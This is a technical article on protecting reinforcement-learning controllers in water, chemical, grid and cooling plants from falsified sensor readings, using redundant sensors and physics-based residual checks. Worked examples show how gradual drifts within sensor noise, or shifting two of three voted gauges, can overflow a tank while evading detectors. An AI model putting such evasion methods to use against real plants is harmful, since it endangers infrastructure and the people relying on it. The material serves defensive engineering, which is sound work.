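# Physics-based checks and redundant sensors for protecting learned controllers from false readings

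## How a learned controller uses sensor readings and where a check fits

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for physical equipment, such as how far to open a valve, how fast to run a fan, or how much of a chemical to dose. Someone who alters a reading on its way to the controller can push a tank or a reactor out of its safe range without touching the controller. Physics-based checks defend against this by testing whether the readings are physically consistent with each other. Water entering a tank raises its level, and current entering a junction also leaves it, so a false reading will often contradict the others. Redundant sensors, which provide the same quantity directly or by calculation, give the engineer more chances to catch a false reading.

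### The feedback loop

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides a control system into four parts. The plant is the physical process. Sensors measure it and send a series of values to the controller. The controller uses those values to compute a command, such as opening a valve by 10 percent, and an actuator carries it out. A network usually links the parts, and it is one of the places where an attacker can interfere with measurements before they reach the controller.

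The true value of the measured quantity is *z*, the reading that reaches the controller is *y*, the command that leaves it is *u*, and what the actuator does is *v*. In normal operation, ignoring noise, *y = z*, *u = K(y)* and *v = u*, where *K* is the control law the engineers installed. A false reading breaks the first equality, an attacker who takes over the controller breaks the second, and a tampered command breaks the third. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. False sensor readings are attacks on observations.

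Errors accumulate because the loop is closed. Each command changes the plant, the sensors measure the changed plant, and the controller uses those readings to choose the next command. A reading that stays wrong for many steps leaves the plant with surplus water, heat or pressure.

### Policies and fixed control rules

A widely used *K* in industry is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, give it in this form:

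$$u_t = K_p e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\sum_{k=0}^{t} e_k + K_p \tau_d (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is the wanted value minus the measured value at step *t*, and $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ are three constants that an engineer tunes. A false level reading that is 0.1 metres too low adds $0.1K_p$ to the first term at once, and the second term keeps growing for as long as the error lasts.

A policy, π, is a function shaped by training that replaces the formula. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy network's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chemical engineers typically do this on a simulator for safety, as Bloor and colleagues note. The policy's observation is the set of readings it receives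 at one time step.

Fixed rules are vulnerable to false readings too. The *Gym4ReaL* (2025) benchmark includes a simulated town water network whose default rules switch pumps according to the current tank level, so a false level could make them switch a pump at the wrong time. Unlike with fixed rules, nobody can work out a learned policy's response by reading a formula, so its sensitivity to each reading, alone and in combination, has to be measured. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a policy to discount suspect readings. If the simulator's sensors are always accurate, a policy earns the most reward by relying on them completely.

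### Where learned controllers run

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has the longest public record among the cases here. Yokogawa (2023) described a 35-day field test, announced in March 2022, in which AI ran part of a chemical plant where staff had previously set the control valves by hand. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This step strips corrosive gases out of natural gas. The company trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. In a Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*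 (2026), Yokogawa announced that its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026, one of them named "AI control".

Water treatment is a second use. In Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people, software from the startup RL Core Technologies reads the drinking-water plant's sensors and continually adjusts the chemical doses and how often the filters are washed (Hemmadi, 2025, *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*). According to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, the software could cut chemical use by 13 percent and water wasted in washing by 15 percent. The company, now called RLCore, launched a general product for dosing, pumping and aeration in June 2026. The product runs on top of a plant's existing controls, and operators can take over at any time, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore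 launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*.

The most detailed account comes from data centres. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on historical records because they judged simulators of a server room too inaccurate. For a room with 11 cooling units, the policy receives about 80 numbers every two to five minutes and uses them to set each unit's fan speed and valve opening, 22 values in all. Over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, it saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy without breaking a temperature limit. They wrote that most data centres still relied on hand-tuned PID controllers. By August 2026, operators were increasingly using AI for this job, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), although the savings they report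 are not always comparable.

At Drayton Valley, the operators set the range within which the software may change the plant. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only limits commands, and a command well inside that range can still be wrong for the plant's true state. RLCore advertises that its product needs no digital twin (a running simulation of the plant) and no complex physics model. A plant that buys such a controller therefore does not get a model to check the readings against, and someone has to build one separately.

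### The attack, stated formally

An attack on observations initially changes only the state the policy receives, not the plant's true state. The policy issues a command that would suit the false state, and the real plant responds to that command. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

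An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *R*, the factor γ, and a probability *p(s′ | s, a)* that the plant moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary ν, a function that takes the true state *s* and returns the state that the policy sees. The difference between the two is the perturbation. The adversary may only choose from a set *B(s)* of permitted false states, for instance those within a bounded measurement error, since an adversary with no limit at all makes the problem trivial. The expected reward from state *s* onward is then

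$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')]$$

The adversary alters only the readings the policy receives, while the physics and the reward still depend on the true state.

For a fixed policy the worst adversary is computable in principle: at every state, take the false state in *B(s)* that leads to the lowest value. The damage can be total. In a three-state example, an adversary who swaps the observed states reduces the ordinary optimal policy to zero reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. Training has no general cure for this either, because Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy which is best in every state under the worst adversary does not always exist. What they could prove is a bound:

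$$\max_s \{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))$$

The left side is the largest loss an adversary can cause. On the right, the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the policy's choice of action shifts when it receives $\hat s$ instead of *s*, and α depends only on γ and the largest possible reward.

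The bound's numerical value is nearly useless for a real plant. With γ = 0.99, α is almost 20,000 times the largest reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative unless the shift in the policy is below about 1 percent. The bound is much more useful for showing where defences can act. One way to shrink its right side is to make the policy less sensitive, which Zhang and colleagues did with a penalty during training. The other is to shrink *B(s)*. A physical check does this in effect, because any false reading that contradicts the physics strongly enough to raise an alarm drops out of the set that an attacker can use unnoticed.

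These theorems assume an adversary that looks only at the current state and never changes its method. They do not cover attacks in which a perturbation grows over an hour, which a real attacker can carry out.

### From sensor to command

The defences follow the path of a reading. When readings arrive from the network, the first defence compares sensors that should agree, such as two level gauges on one tank. Next, a physical check uses a model to predict each reading from earlier readings and commands, and computes the residual, which is the reading minus the prediction. A statistical test raises an alarm if the residual is large enough. A filter may then combine the model with the readings to estimate the plant's true state, so that the policy acts on the estimate instead of the raw values. After the policy computes its command, the response to an alarm may hold back or replace that command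 before it reaches the actuator.

In Urbina and colleagues' architecture, the detector sits beside the controller, receives both the readings and the commands, and can trigger a change in what goes out to the actuators. They assume that the detector is trustworthy, and the protection depends heavily on that assumption. A check that runs inside the sensor housing will approve a true reading that an attacker then alters on its way to the policy. The check therefore has to receive the same values as the policy, at the last point before the policy uses them.

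### The example tank

As a hypothetical example, a water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and overflows at 0.3 metres above its normal maximum level. Water flows in through an inlet valve at 0.02 cubic metres per second and out to consumers at the same rate, so the level stays constant. A level sensor with noise of 5 millimetres reports every 10 seconds, and flow meters on both pipes are accurate to 1 percent. A learned policy reads the level and both flows and sets the inlet valve. It admits 0.03 cubic metres per second whenever the level is at least 0.1 metres below the normal maximum, and eases back to 0.02 as the level approaches that maximum.

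The water is at the normal maximum when an attacker begins to subtract 0.4 metres from every level reading. Because the readings are now too low, the policy opens the valve to fill the tank. Inflow then exceeds outflow by 0.01 cubic metres per second, which raises the water in the 10-square-metre tank by 1 millimetre per second. The table gives levels in metres relative to the normal maximum and leaves out noise. Each prediction is the previous reading plus the rise calculated from the flow meter readings.

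| Seconds since the attack began | True level | Reading | Predicted reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The tank overflows after five minutes, although every command was normal for a low tank. The first false reading shows the level dropping 0.4 metres in 10 seconds, which would require 4 cubic metres to leave the tank, twenty times what the outflow meter shows. The residual is 80 times the noise, but it appears only once because the false level then rises as the flows predict. If an operator dismisses that one alarm as a glitch, this check will not raise another.

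The effect of a perturbation depends on its size and how long it lasts. If the attacker had subtracted only 0.2 metres, the policy would have eased the valve back as the reading neared the normal maximum, and the water would have settled 0.2 metres too high without spilling. A single false reading, followed by true ones, would have raised the water by 1 centimetre.

### Noise, faults and attacks

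Sensor noise in the tank scatters readings a few millimetres around the true level and averages out. A fault is a breakdown, such as a gauge that sticks or slowly drifts. In an attack, someone deliberately alters the readings and can choose the alteration for its effect on the policy. A single reading may look the same in all three cases. Urbina and colleagues point out that when an intake valve opens and the level doesn't rise, the cause may be an attack or a broken device, and a residual alone is not enough to tell which.

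Engineers have built fault detectors for more than four decades, and physics-based checks use mostly the same methods. But engineers designed those detectors for equipment failures and accidents, which do not adapt. For example, a majority vote among three level gauges handles one broken gauge well, because two gauges seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. An attacker on a network that all three gauges share can shift two of the readings together, and the vote then rejects the only correct one.

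Thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose the attacker on the example tank replaces the sudden jump with a gradual drift, so that the reading falls a further 5 millimetres below the true level at each step. Each residual is then about the size of the noise, so a test that judges residuals one at a time cannot flag them without also raising frequent false alarms. The policy keeps adding water to correct the apparent shortfall, and the tank overflows in just under twelve minutes.

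## Measuring how far readings within sensor noise can move the policy

The drifting attack on the example tank changed the level reading by only 5 millimetres at a time, but by the end the reading was more than a third of a metre wrong. If a policy combines many sensors, an attacker can move the command a long way with a smaller error in each reading. The attacker can choose the direction of each error so that they all push the command the same way, whereas noise raises some readings and lowers others, so its effects on the command mostly cancel.

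### Continuous commands

Suppose the command *u* is a single number, such as a valve opening, and the policy computes it from *n* readings. The gradient *g* lists how much *u* changes per unit change in each reading. Small errors $\delta_i$ in the readings then change the command by

$$\Delta u \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i$$

If the errors are independent noise of standard deviation *s*, their variances add. The command then varies with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$, which is *s* times the Euclidean norm $\|g\|_2$. An attacker who may shift each reading by at most *ks* moves the command furthest by using the whole *ks* on every sensor, upward where $g_i$ is positive and downward where it is negative. That moves the command by $ks\sum|g_i|$, or $ks\|g\|_1$. The attacker's shift, in standard deviations of the command's normal noise, is therefore

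$$k \;\le\; k\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \;\le\; k\sqrt{n}$$

The ratio equals *k* when only one reading matters and *k*√*n* when all readings matter equally. If noise levels differ between sensors, the engineer first divides each reading by its sensor's noise level.

The example tank is at the low end, because its command depends almost entirely on the level. If its policy closes the valve linearly as the level rises, a 5-millimetre error changes the inflow by 0.0005 cubic metres per second, or 2.5 percent of the normal flow. Zhan and colleagues' data-centre cooling policy receives about 80 numbers, so errors within noise could move one of its commands by up to nine times as much as noise typically does.

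Suppose 100 sensors affect the command equally, and an attacker shifts each reading by 0.3 standard deviations of its noise. No single reading looks odd, but the command moves by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations of its normal noise. The attack barely changes the result of a chi-squared test, which divides each residual by the standard deviation of its noise and sums the squares. That sum normally averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the attack adds only 100 × 0.3² = 9.

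A test that weights the residuals $r_i$ by the policy's own gradient does far better:

$$d = \frac{\sum g_i r_i}{s\,\|g\|_2}$$

Without an attack, *d* averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1; under this attack, it averages 3. If the engineer sets both thresholds to give one false alarm per hundred readings, the chi-squared test catches a single attacked set of readings about 5 percent of the time, and the directional test catches it about two-thirds of the time. The average of *d* under attack is the shift in the command, in units of its normal noise. An attacker can therefore lower this average only by moving the command less, as long as the assumptions hold.

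Those assumptions are hard to meet. The noise must be independent, roughly Gaussian and of known size, and the policy must be nearly linear over the perturbation. The physical model must not have a bias shared across sensors, because a common model error of 0.3 noise units gives exactly the same *d* as the attack. The false shift must also appear in the residuals, but it disappears from them once the model predicts from earlier false readings, as happened in the tank after the first step. Each command needs its own direction, and an ordinary test is still needed for faults that leave the command unchanged.

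The effect of a persistent attack also accumulates faster than noise, and a filter that can average out the noise won't remove it. Over 100 steps, independent noise in the command adds up to about 10 standard deviations, whereas a constant shift of 3 standard deviations adds up to 300.

To measure *g*, an engineer can differentiate the network at many recorded plant states. If the vendor supplies a sealed product, the engineer can approximate the same numbers by shifting one input at a time in an offline copy. The engineer should then search for the most harmful perturbation within the limit, because the worst states matter more than the average and a gradient describes only the effect of very small errors.

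### Switching decisions

A policy that turns a pump on or off usually computes a score for each option and takes the higher one. Its sensitivity to false readings can be measured from the gap *m* between the two scores, with gradient *h*, because the gradient of the on/off command itself is zero everywhere except at the switching point. To first order, an attacker can flip the switch whenever $ks\|h\|_1$ exceeds *m*, while noise seldom flips it once *m* exceeds about three standard deviations, or $3s\|h\|_2$. With 100 equally important sensors and *k* = 1, the attacker can flip the switch at gaps of up to 10 standard deviations, a size at which noise alone practically never would. The engineer should therefore report the share of operating time during which an attacker could flip the switch.

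Research on classifiers, which also choose between options, finds the same square-root factor. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures perturbations by their total Euclidean length and proves that, up to constant factors, random noise typically has to be √*n* times as long as the worst perturbation to change a decision. In a linear example with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the factor at 15 or more. Testing with random noise can miss harmful perturbations completely. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes conditions under which the chance of hitting one at random shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

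If a perturbation changes which action the policy chooses, the new action has its full effect however small the perturbation was. In an attack on a policy that plays the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image can record. The policy went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21.

False readings can do less damage when a controller has more than two options. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) simulated a building's battery controller on recorded weather and electricity data. They tested two attacks, both limited to changes of 0.05 in most normalized readings. The first changed about 99 percent of the choices of a policy with 20 charging levels, but electricity use rose only from 88 to 91 percent of what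 the building would use without the controller. Most changes were to a nearby level, which a plain on/off pump doesn't have. The second, stronger attack aimed to turn charging into discharging and the reverse. It reversed 26 percent of that policy's decisions, compared with 96 percent for a policy with continuous commands. The two policies came from different training algorithms, but when the researchers compared both command types under one algorithm, discrete levels still cut the attack's effect by about three quarters.

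### Measured losses

Few experiments take their perturbation limits from a real instrument. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) limits perturbations to the observed sensor noise, which was 1 percent for each value in one sensor's time series and 0.1 percent for a second sensor. The network in this study estimates how much fuel an engine has injected, so it supplies a controller with a reading and is not itself a policy.

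Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track (*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, 2026). Chung and Zhang simulated a policy that sets transformers, capacitors, inverters and batteries on a 123-node test grid (*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, 2026). The table compares their results with those for two of Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots. "Random" means random errors within the same limit.

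| Study | Task and measure | Limit on each reading | No attack | Random | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Fuel estimate, mean error | 1% and 0.1%, from observed noise | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One-legged robot, reward | 0.075, normalized | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanoid robot, reward | 0.075, normalized | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
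| Fan and colleagues | Wheeled robot, runs that left the track | 0.1, encoded readings | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 17 of 19 |
| Chung and Zhang | Grid, voltage violations | 0.1 | 650 | not reported | 5,437 |

The gap between random and optimized errors is large wherever both are reported. But only the fuel result shows that errors within an instrument's actual noise can do this much harm. The wheeled robot's policy reads speed, turning rate and 128 numbers that a neural network extracts from the camera image, and a change of 0.1 in those 128 numbers doesn't correspond to any known camera noise. The grid study uses a limit of 0.1, chosen to challenge the policy without creating unrealistic states. If that limit uses the same scale as the voltages, it is 10 percent of the nominal voltage, twice the permitted deviation of 5 percent. A false reading that large could make a dangerous voltage look normal,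 so the result is little evidence of what errors within sensor noise can do.

Other studies set the limit differently. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) allows two standard deviations of a pendulum's ordinary movement, which is not sensor noise either. For their least conspicuous attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.03 for most readings, until 97.6 percent of the changes between successive readings fell within the normal range. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) sets the limit from data on uncertain power flows, using conformal prediction, a method that calibrates a range to contain a chosen share of errors. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) recommends a perturbation strong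 enough to teach robustness but weak enough to leave the task solvable. That rule is sensible for training, but an engineer can't use it to check whether the limit matches the noise of a particular pressure gauge.

A fixed limit also describes Gaussian noise poorly, because large errors are rare but possible. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) instead penalizes the simulated attacker for departing from a known noise distribution. For a plant, readings recorded under steady conditions can supply that distribution.

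How harm is measured matters as much as the limit, and an engineer should count overflows, voltage violations or whatever else the plant must avoid rather than rely on reward. In one of Fan and colleagues' driving simulations, reward stayed within 4 percent of normal while the average number of speed violations per run rose from 0.01 to 11.93. In the grid study, the attack that caused the most voltage violations reduced reward less than a cruder one. Keeping the network secret does not remove the need for this test, since Fan and colleagues built their attack on the wheeled robot from recordings of driving, without access to the policy.

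### Limiting the gradient

The most direct remedy is a Lipschitz limit, a number *L* such that the command never changes by more than *L* times the change in the readings:

$$\|\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\|_2 \le L\,\|y_1-y_2\|_2$$

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built such a limit into a policy that swings a pendulum upright. With *L* = 4, reward without an attack was −157, compared with −153 for an unrestricted policy. The restricted policy kept the pendulum up under a small optimized attack, while the unrestricted one could not. Lowering *L* to 3 harmed performance because the best policy for this task switches sharply. The way the limit is imposed also matters. In Pong, spectral normalization, a common method that scales down each layer of the network separately, was so restrictive that policies with *L* of 20 or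 less never learned to win.

A Lipschitz limit *L* on the policy reduces the effects of both noise and attacks, but an attack can still move a command further than noise can. Noise of size *s* per sensor can move a single command by at most about *Ls*, while an attacker limited to *ks* on each of *n* sensors can move it by up to *Lks*√*n*. A training penalty on the sum of absolute gradients would more directly reduce how far an attacker can move the command.

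*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes networks with a built-in limit from penalties added during training. For policies with several commands, both methods act on the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual commands. According to *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noise can make the commands fluctuate no faster than the Jacobian's norm times the rate at which the noise changes. Penalizing the Jacobian can slow training. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), which trains simulated characters to walk and do backflips, an ordinary network with the penalty needed almost twice as many training iterations, each about 1.5 times slower. A network built from time-varying linear policies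 avoided most of that extra training time.

Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the policy raised the one-legged robot's reward under the strongest attack from 734 to 1,224 without lowering its normal reward, but the attack still reduced reward by two thirds from normal. Fan and colleagues tested penalties of this type on simulated vehicles. The best version cut violations per run on a circular course from 96.8 to 0.8, but normal reward on a drone task fell from 1,137 to 553.

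Adversarial training, in which the policy is trained on deliberately perturbed readings, has a mixed record. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it sharply reduced the one-legged robot's reward without attacks, to 174 or less. Chung and Zhang introduced attacks only after 1,000 training episodes, and then only half the time. Their policy had no voltage violations under either attack they tried, and it performed slightly better without attacks. However, both attacks were of the kind used in training, and resisting those is weak evidence that a policy will resist others. In Fan and colleagues' tests against a different attack, adversarially trained policies still had 65 to 72 violations per run on the circular course, and they did worse than the undefended policy on the drone task.

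### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the limit has more than a stated effect, and it replaces the search for a bad one. Wong and colleagues used a network with only 32 hidden units, so they could compute its exact worst case for 1,000 test examples in 15 to 20 minutes. Training against the provable bound reduced the worst-case error from 45.6 to 16.5 percent but raised the normal error from 6.6 to 10.8 percent.

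*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews methods for policies whose readings may be perturbed. CARRL passes the range of possible readings through the network layer by layer and picks the action with the best guaranteed score. CROP averages each action's score over inputs with added noise, then uses the gap between the top two averages to calculate how large a perturbation must be to change the choice. The paper's own method certifies a lower bound on a risk-adjusted measure of total reward. Training the policy to avoid risk raised that bound up to a point, but further caution lowered it.

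For continuous outputs, *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) builds on percentile smoothing, which runs a network many times with Gaussian noise of size σ added to its input and uses the median output. Under any perturbation of Euclidean length ε, the smoothed output stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of those runs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example with 100 sensors, ε is 3 noise units. Setting σ to 3 as well guarantees that the command stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles, but the policy must then work with added noise three times as large as the sensors' own. If the policy is linear, this range is exactly as wide as the shift an attacker could cause without smoothing, so smoothing provides a proven bound on the shift but does not reduce it.

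Adding sensors makes this worse because, for a fixed limit per sensor, ε grows with √*n*. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that the per-sensor limit smoothing can certify shrinks correspondingly. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that, for large enough images, the necessary noise hides the useful signal.

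Perturbations also add up over time when the certificate sets one budget for a whole run, as in Li and colleagues' method. An attacker who shifts each of 100 sensors by 0.3 noise units every 10 seconds produces a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 3 at each step, but 57 over an hour. A certificate for a budget of 3 therefore covers only one such step.

A smooth policy also cannot fix a plant that operates too close to its limits. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing a safer operating point to crossing a valley in fog, when a wider bridge is better even if it is longer. Some of Fan and colleagues' simulated cars drove more slowly, earned 7 to 15 percent less reward, and had no violations at perturbation limits up to 0.1. In the example tank, lowering the target level by 0.15 metres would reduce the stored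 water by 1.5 cubic metres. Under the original attack, which subtracted 0.4 metres from every reading, the water would then settle 5 centimetres below the overflow.

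## Choosing the physical relations to check

Physical checks can reveal that a reading is false, whereas a less sensitive policy and a safer operating point only limit the damage it does. The checks work best with relations that vary little in normal operation. For example, a false shift of 20 centimetres is hard to spot in a tank level that swings by two metres a day, but it stands out if the reported level normally stays within 2 centimetres of the level calculated from the flows.

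### Conservation of mass and energy

Water is practically incompressible, so in a tank with straight walls and floor area $A$, the level $h$ changes with the difference between inflow and outflow:

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = Q_{in} - Q_{out}$$

Real plants have leaks, unmetered pipes and biased instruments. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, therefore fit the balance to records of normal operation:

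$$\Delta L = \sum_j a_j F_j + c$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in level over 5 seconds, the $F_j$ are the metered flows, and each $a_j$ for a direct inflow or outflow should be close to plus or minus the time step divided by the floor area. The offset $c$ accounts for unmetered losses and sensor bias. They fitted such balances to data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. In one recorded attack, the attacker lowered a level reading by 1 millimetre per second while the metered flows were filling the tank, which broke the balance.

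Energy balances work the same way. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and cooling water removes heat at a rate of $P = c_w\,\rho\,q\,(T_{out}-T_{in})$, where $c_w$ and $\rho$ are the water's specific heat and density, $q$ is its flow rate, and $T_{out}$ and $T_{in}$ are its temperatures on leaving and entering. Water flowing at 1 litre per second and warming by 5 degrees removes about 21 kilowatts. If the servers' measured power draw is 40 kilowatts, this water is their only cooling and the room isn't getting warmer, at least one reading is wrong. Air and walls store heat, so this balance holds over many minutes rather than seconds.

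### Networks, equipment and control rules

Some equations link readings taken at the same moment. In a power grid, the flow along a line depends on the difference between the voltage phase angles at its ends. For small differences, the measured flows are $y = Cx + e$, where $x$ holds the angles, $C$ describes the network and $e$ is measurement error. Urbina and colleagues give the usual estimate of the angles, which weights each measurement by the covariance $W$ of its error, and the residual that follows:

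$$\hat x = (C^T W^{-1} C)^{-1} C^T W^{-1} y, \qquad r = y - C\hat x$$

Suppose three identical lines join substations 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. The flow from 1 to 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. If the meters read 65, 30 and 20 megawatts, the first reading is 15 megawatts higher than the sum of the other two. With equally accurate meters, the estimate leaves a residual of 5 megawatts on each line, so this check shows that a reading is false but not which one.

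Equipment curves link the readings around one machine. A centrifugal pump's head, which is its pressure rise expressed as a height of water, falls roughly with the square of the flow: $H = H_0 - kQ^2$. A pump that produces 50 metres of head at zero flow and 40 metres at 0.1 cubic metres per second cannot produce 48 metres at that same flow. But the curve is nearly flat at low flows. At 0.02 cubic metres per second the head is 49.6 metres, so pressure gauges accurate to half a metre can't distinguish that flow from zero.

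Nijsse and colleagues use a simpler relation for a pump that is either on or off. The flow should be near its normal value when the pump is on and near zero when it is off. They skip the moments when a pump or valve is switching, because the relation briefly fails then. A learned policy that continually adjusts a valve seldom leaves it steady, so the engineer should use a curve of flow against valve position instead.

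Control rules can also serve as checks. *SoK* (2023), a survey of industrial intrusion detection, gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve should be open only when the level is below the maximum. Software can find such rules by searching a record of normal operation for conditions that held throughout. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) distinguishes relations that always hold from those that hold only in a certain plant state, such as filter backwashing. Engineers can also derive relations from design documents, as *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) did for one stage of SWaT and then across three stages. Relations across stages are useful because an attacker who controls the readings of only one stage cannot adjust the others to match.

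A learned policy is a control rule, so a second copy of the network can recompute every command and expose any that someone altered on the way to the valve. This check cannot detect false readings, because the policy and its copy compute the same command from the same reading. It can detect them only if the copy receives the level from another source, such as a model.

Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HydroJEV*, provide a ready list of 13 checks for a water network. Ten of them compare:

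- pump status with pump flow
- each pump's head and flow with a hydraulic model (two checks)
- tank level changes with the inflow meters
- tank levels, pressures and total demand with the model (three checks)
- pump and valve states with the control rules, using first the reported levels and then the modelled ones (two checks)
- the meters at the water source with the pump flows.

The other three use only reported values: whether each pump is on its curve, whether the pressure at a stopped station matches its tank, and whether the metered inflow should already have filled a tank to the level at which its pumps stop. Some attacks report a stopped pump as running. In one simulated test set, a rule that declared an attack whenever one of these three checks failed raised the share of such attacks recognized from 34 to 97 percent.

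### Predicting the next reading

Dynamic models predict a reading from the past. The simplest kind, an autoregressive model, uses only earlier readings $y$, while a linear state-space model also uses the commands or measured inputs $u$:

$$\hat y_{k+1} = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=k-N}^{k} \alpha_i y_i$$

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k + e_k$$

In the second model, $x$ is the plant's state, $\varepsilon$ represents disturbances, and $e$ is sensor noise. An engineer can derive the matrices from physics or fit them to data. For a tank, $x$ is the level, $u$ holds the two flows, and the entries of $B$ are the time step divided by the floor area, one positive and one negative.

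Autoregressive models can be built without knowing which signals are inputs, which is useful in a plant with thousands of unlabelled signals. But a false reading can pass an autoregressive check just by continuing smoothly from the previous false reading. To pass a state-space check, it must also fit what the pumps and valves are doing. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of grid frequency control, an attacker who avoided alarms could shift the frequency only about a tenth as much under a state-space model as under an autoregressive one. Deviations above 0.5 hertz can endanger a grid, and only the state-space model combined with a test that accumulates residuals kept the shift below that.

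If the inputs are unknown, a useful compromise is to predict a signal from another that closely follows it. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs of signals in records from a large US water utility. Predicting one signal with the help of its closest match (correlation 0.9996) left an attacker less room to falsify readings undetected than predicting it from its own past, as long as the attacker altered only one of the two.

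Nonlinear models are necessary where the plant moves far from one operating point, as in a pipe network whose pressure losses rise steeply with flow. But a linear model often works beyond the range its equations suggest. For acid dosing in SWaT, a nonlinear process, Urbina and colleagues used a model in which the pH falls by 0.1 per step, starting 35 steps after the pump switches on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off. The model was accurate enough to detect a false pH reading that kept the acid pump running. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) write in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* that full hydraulic simulators depend on uncertain parameters and scale poorly. They instead calculate violations of conservation laws and supply them to a neural network as inputs. A sensible order is to start with a linear balance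 for each tank or loop and add nonlinear terms where the residuals grow with flow or temperature.

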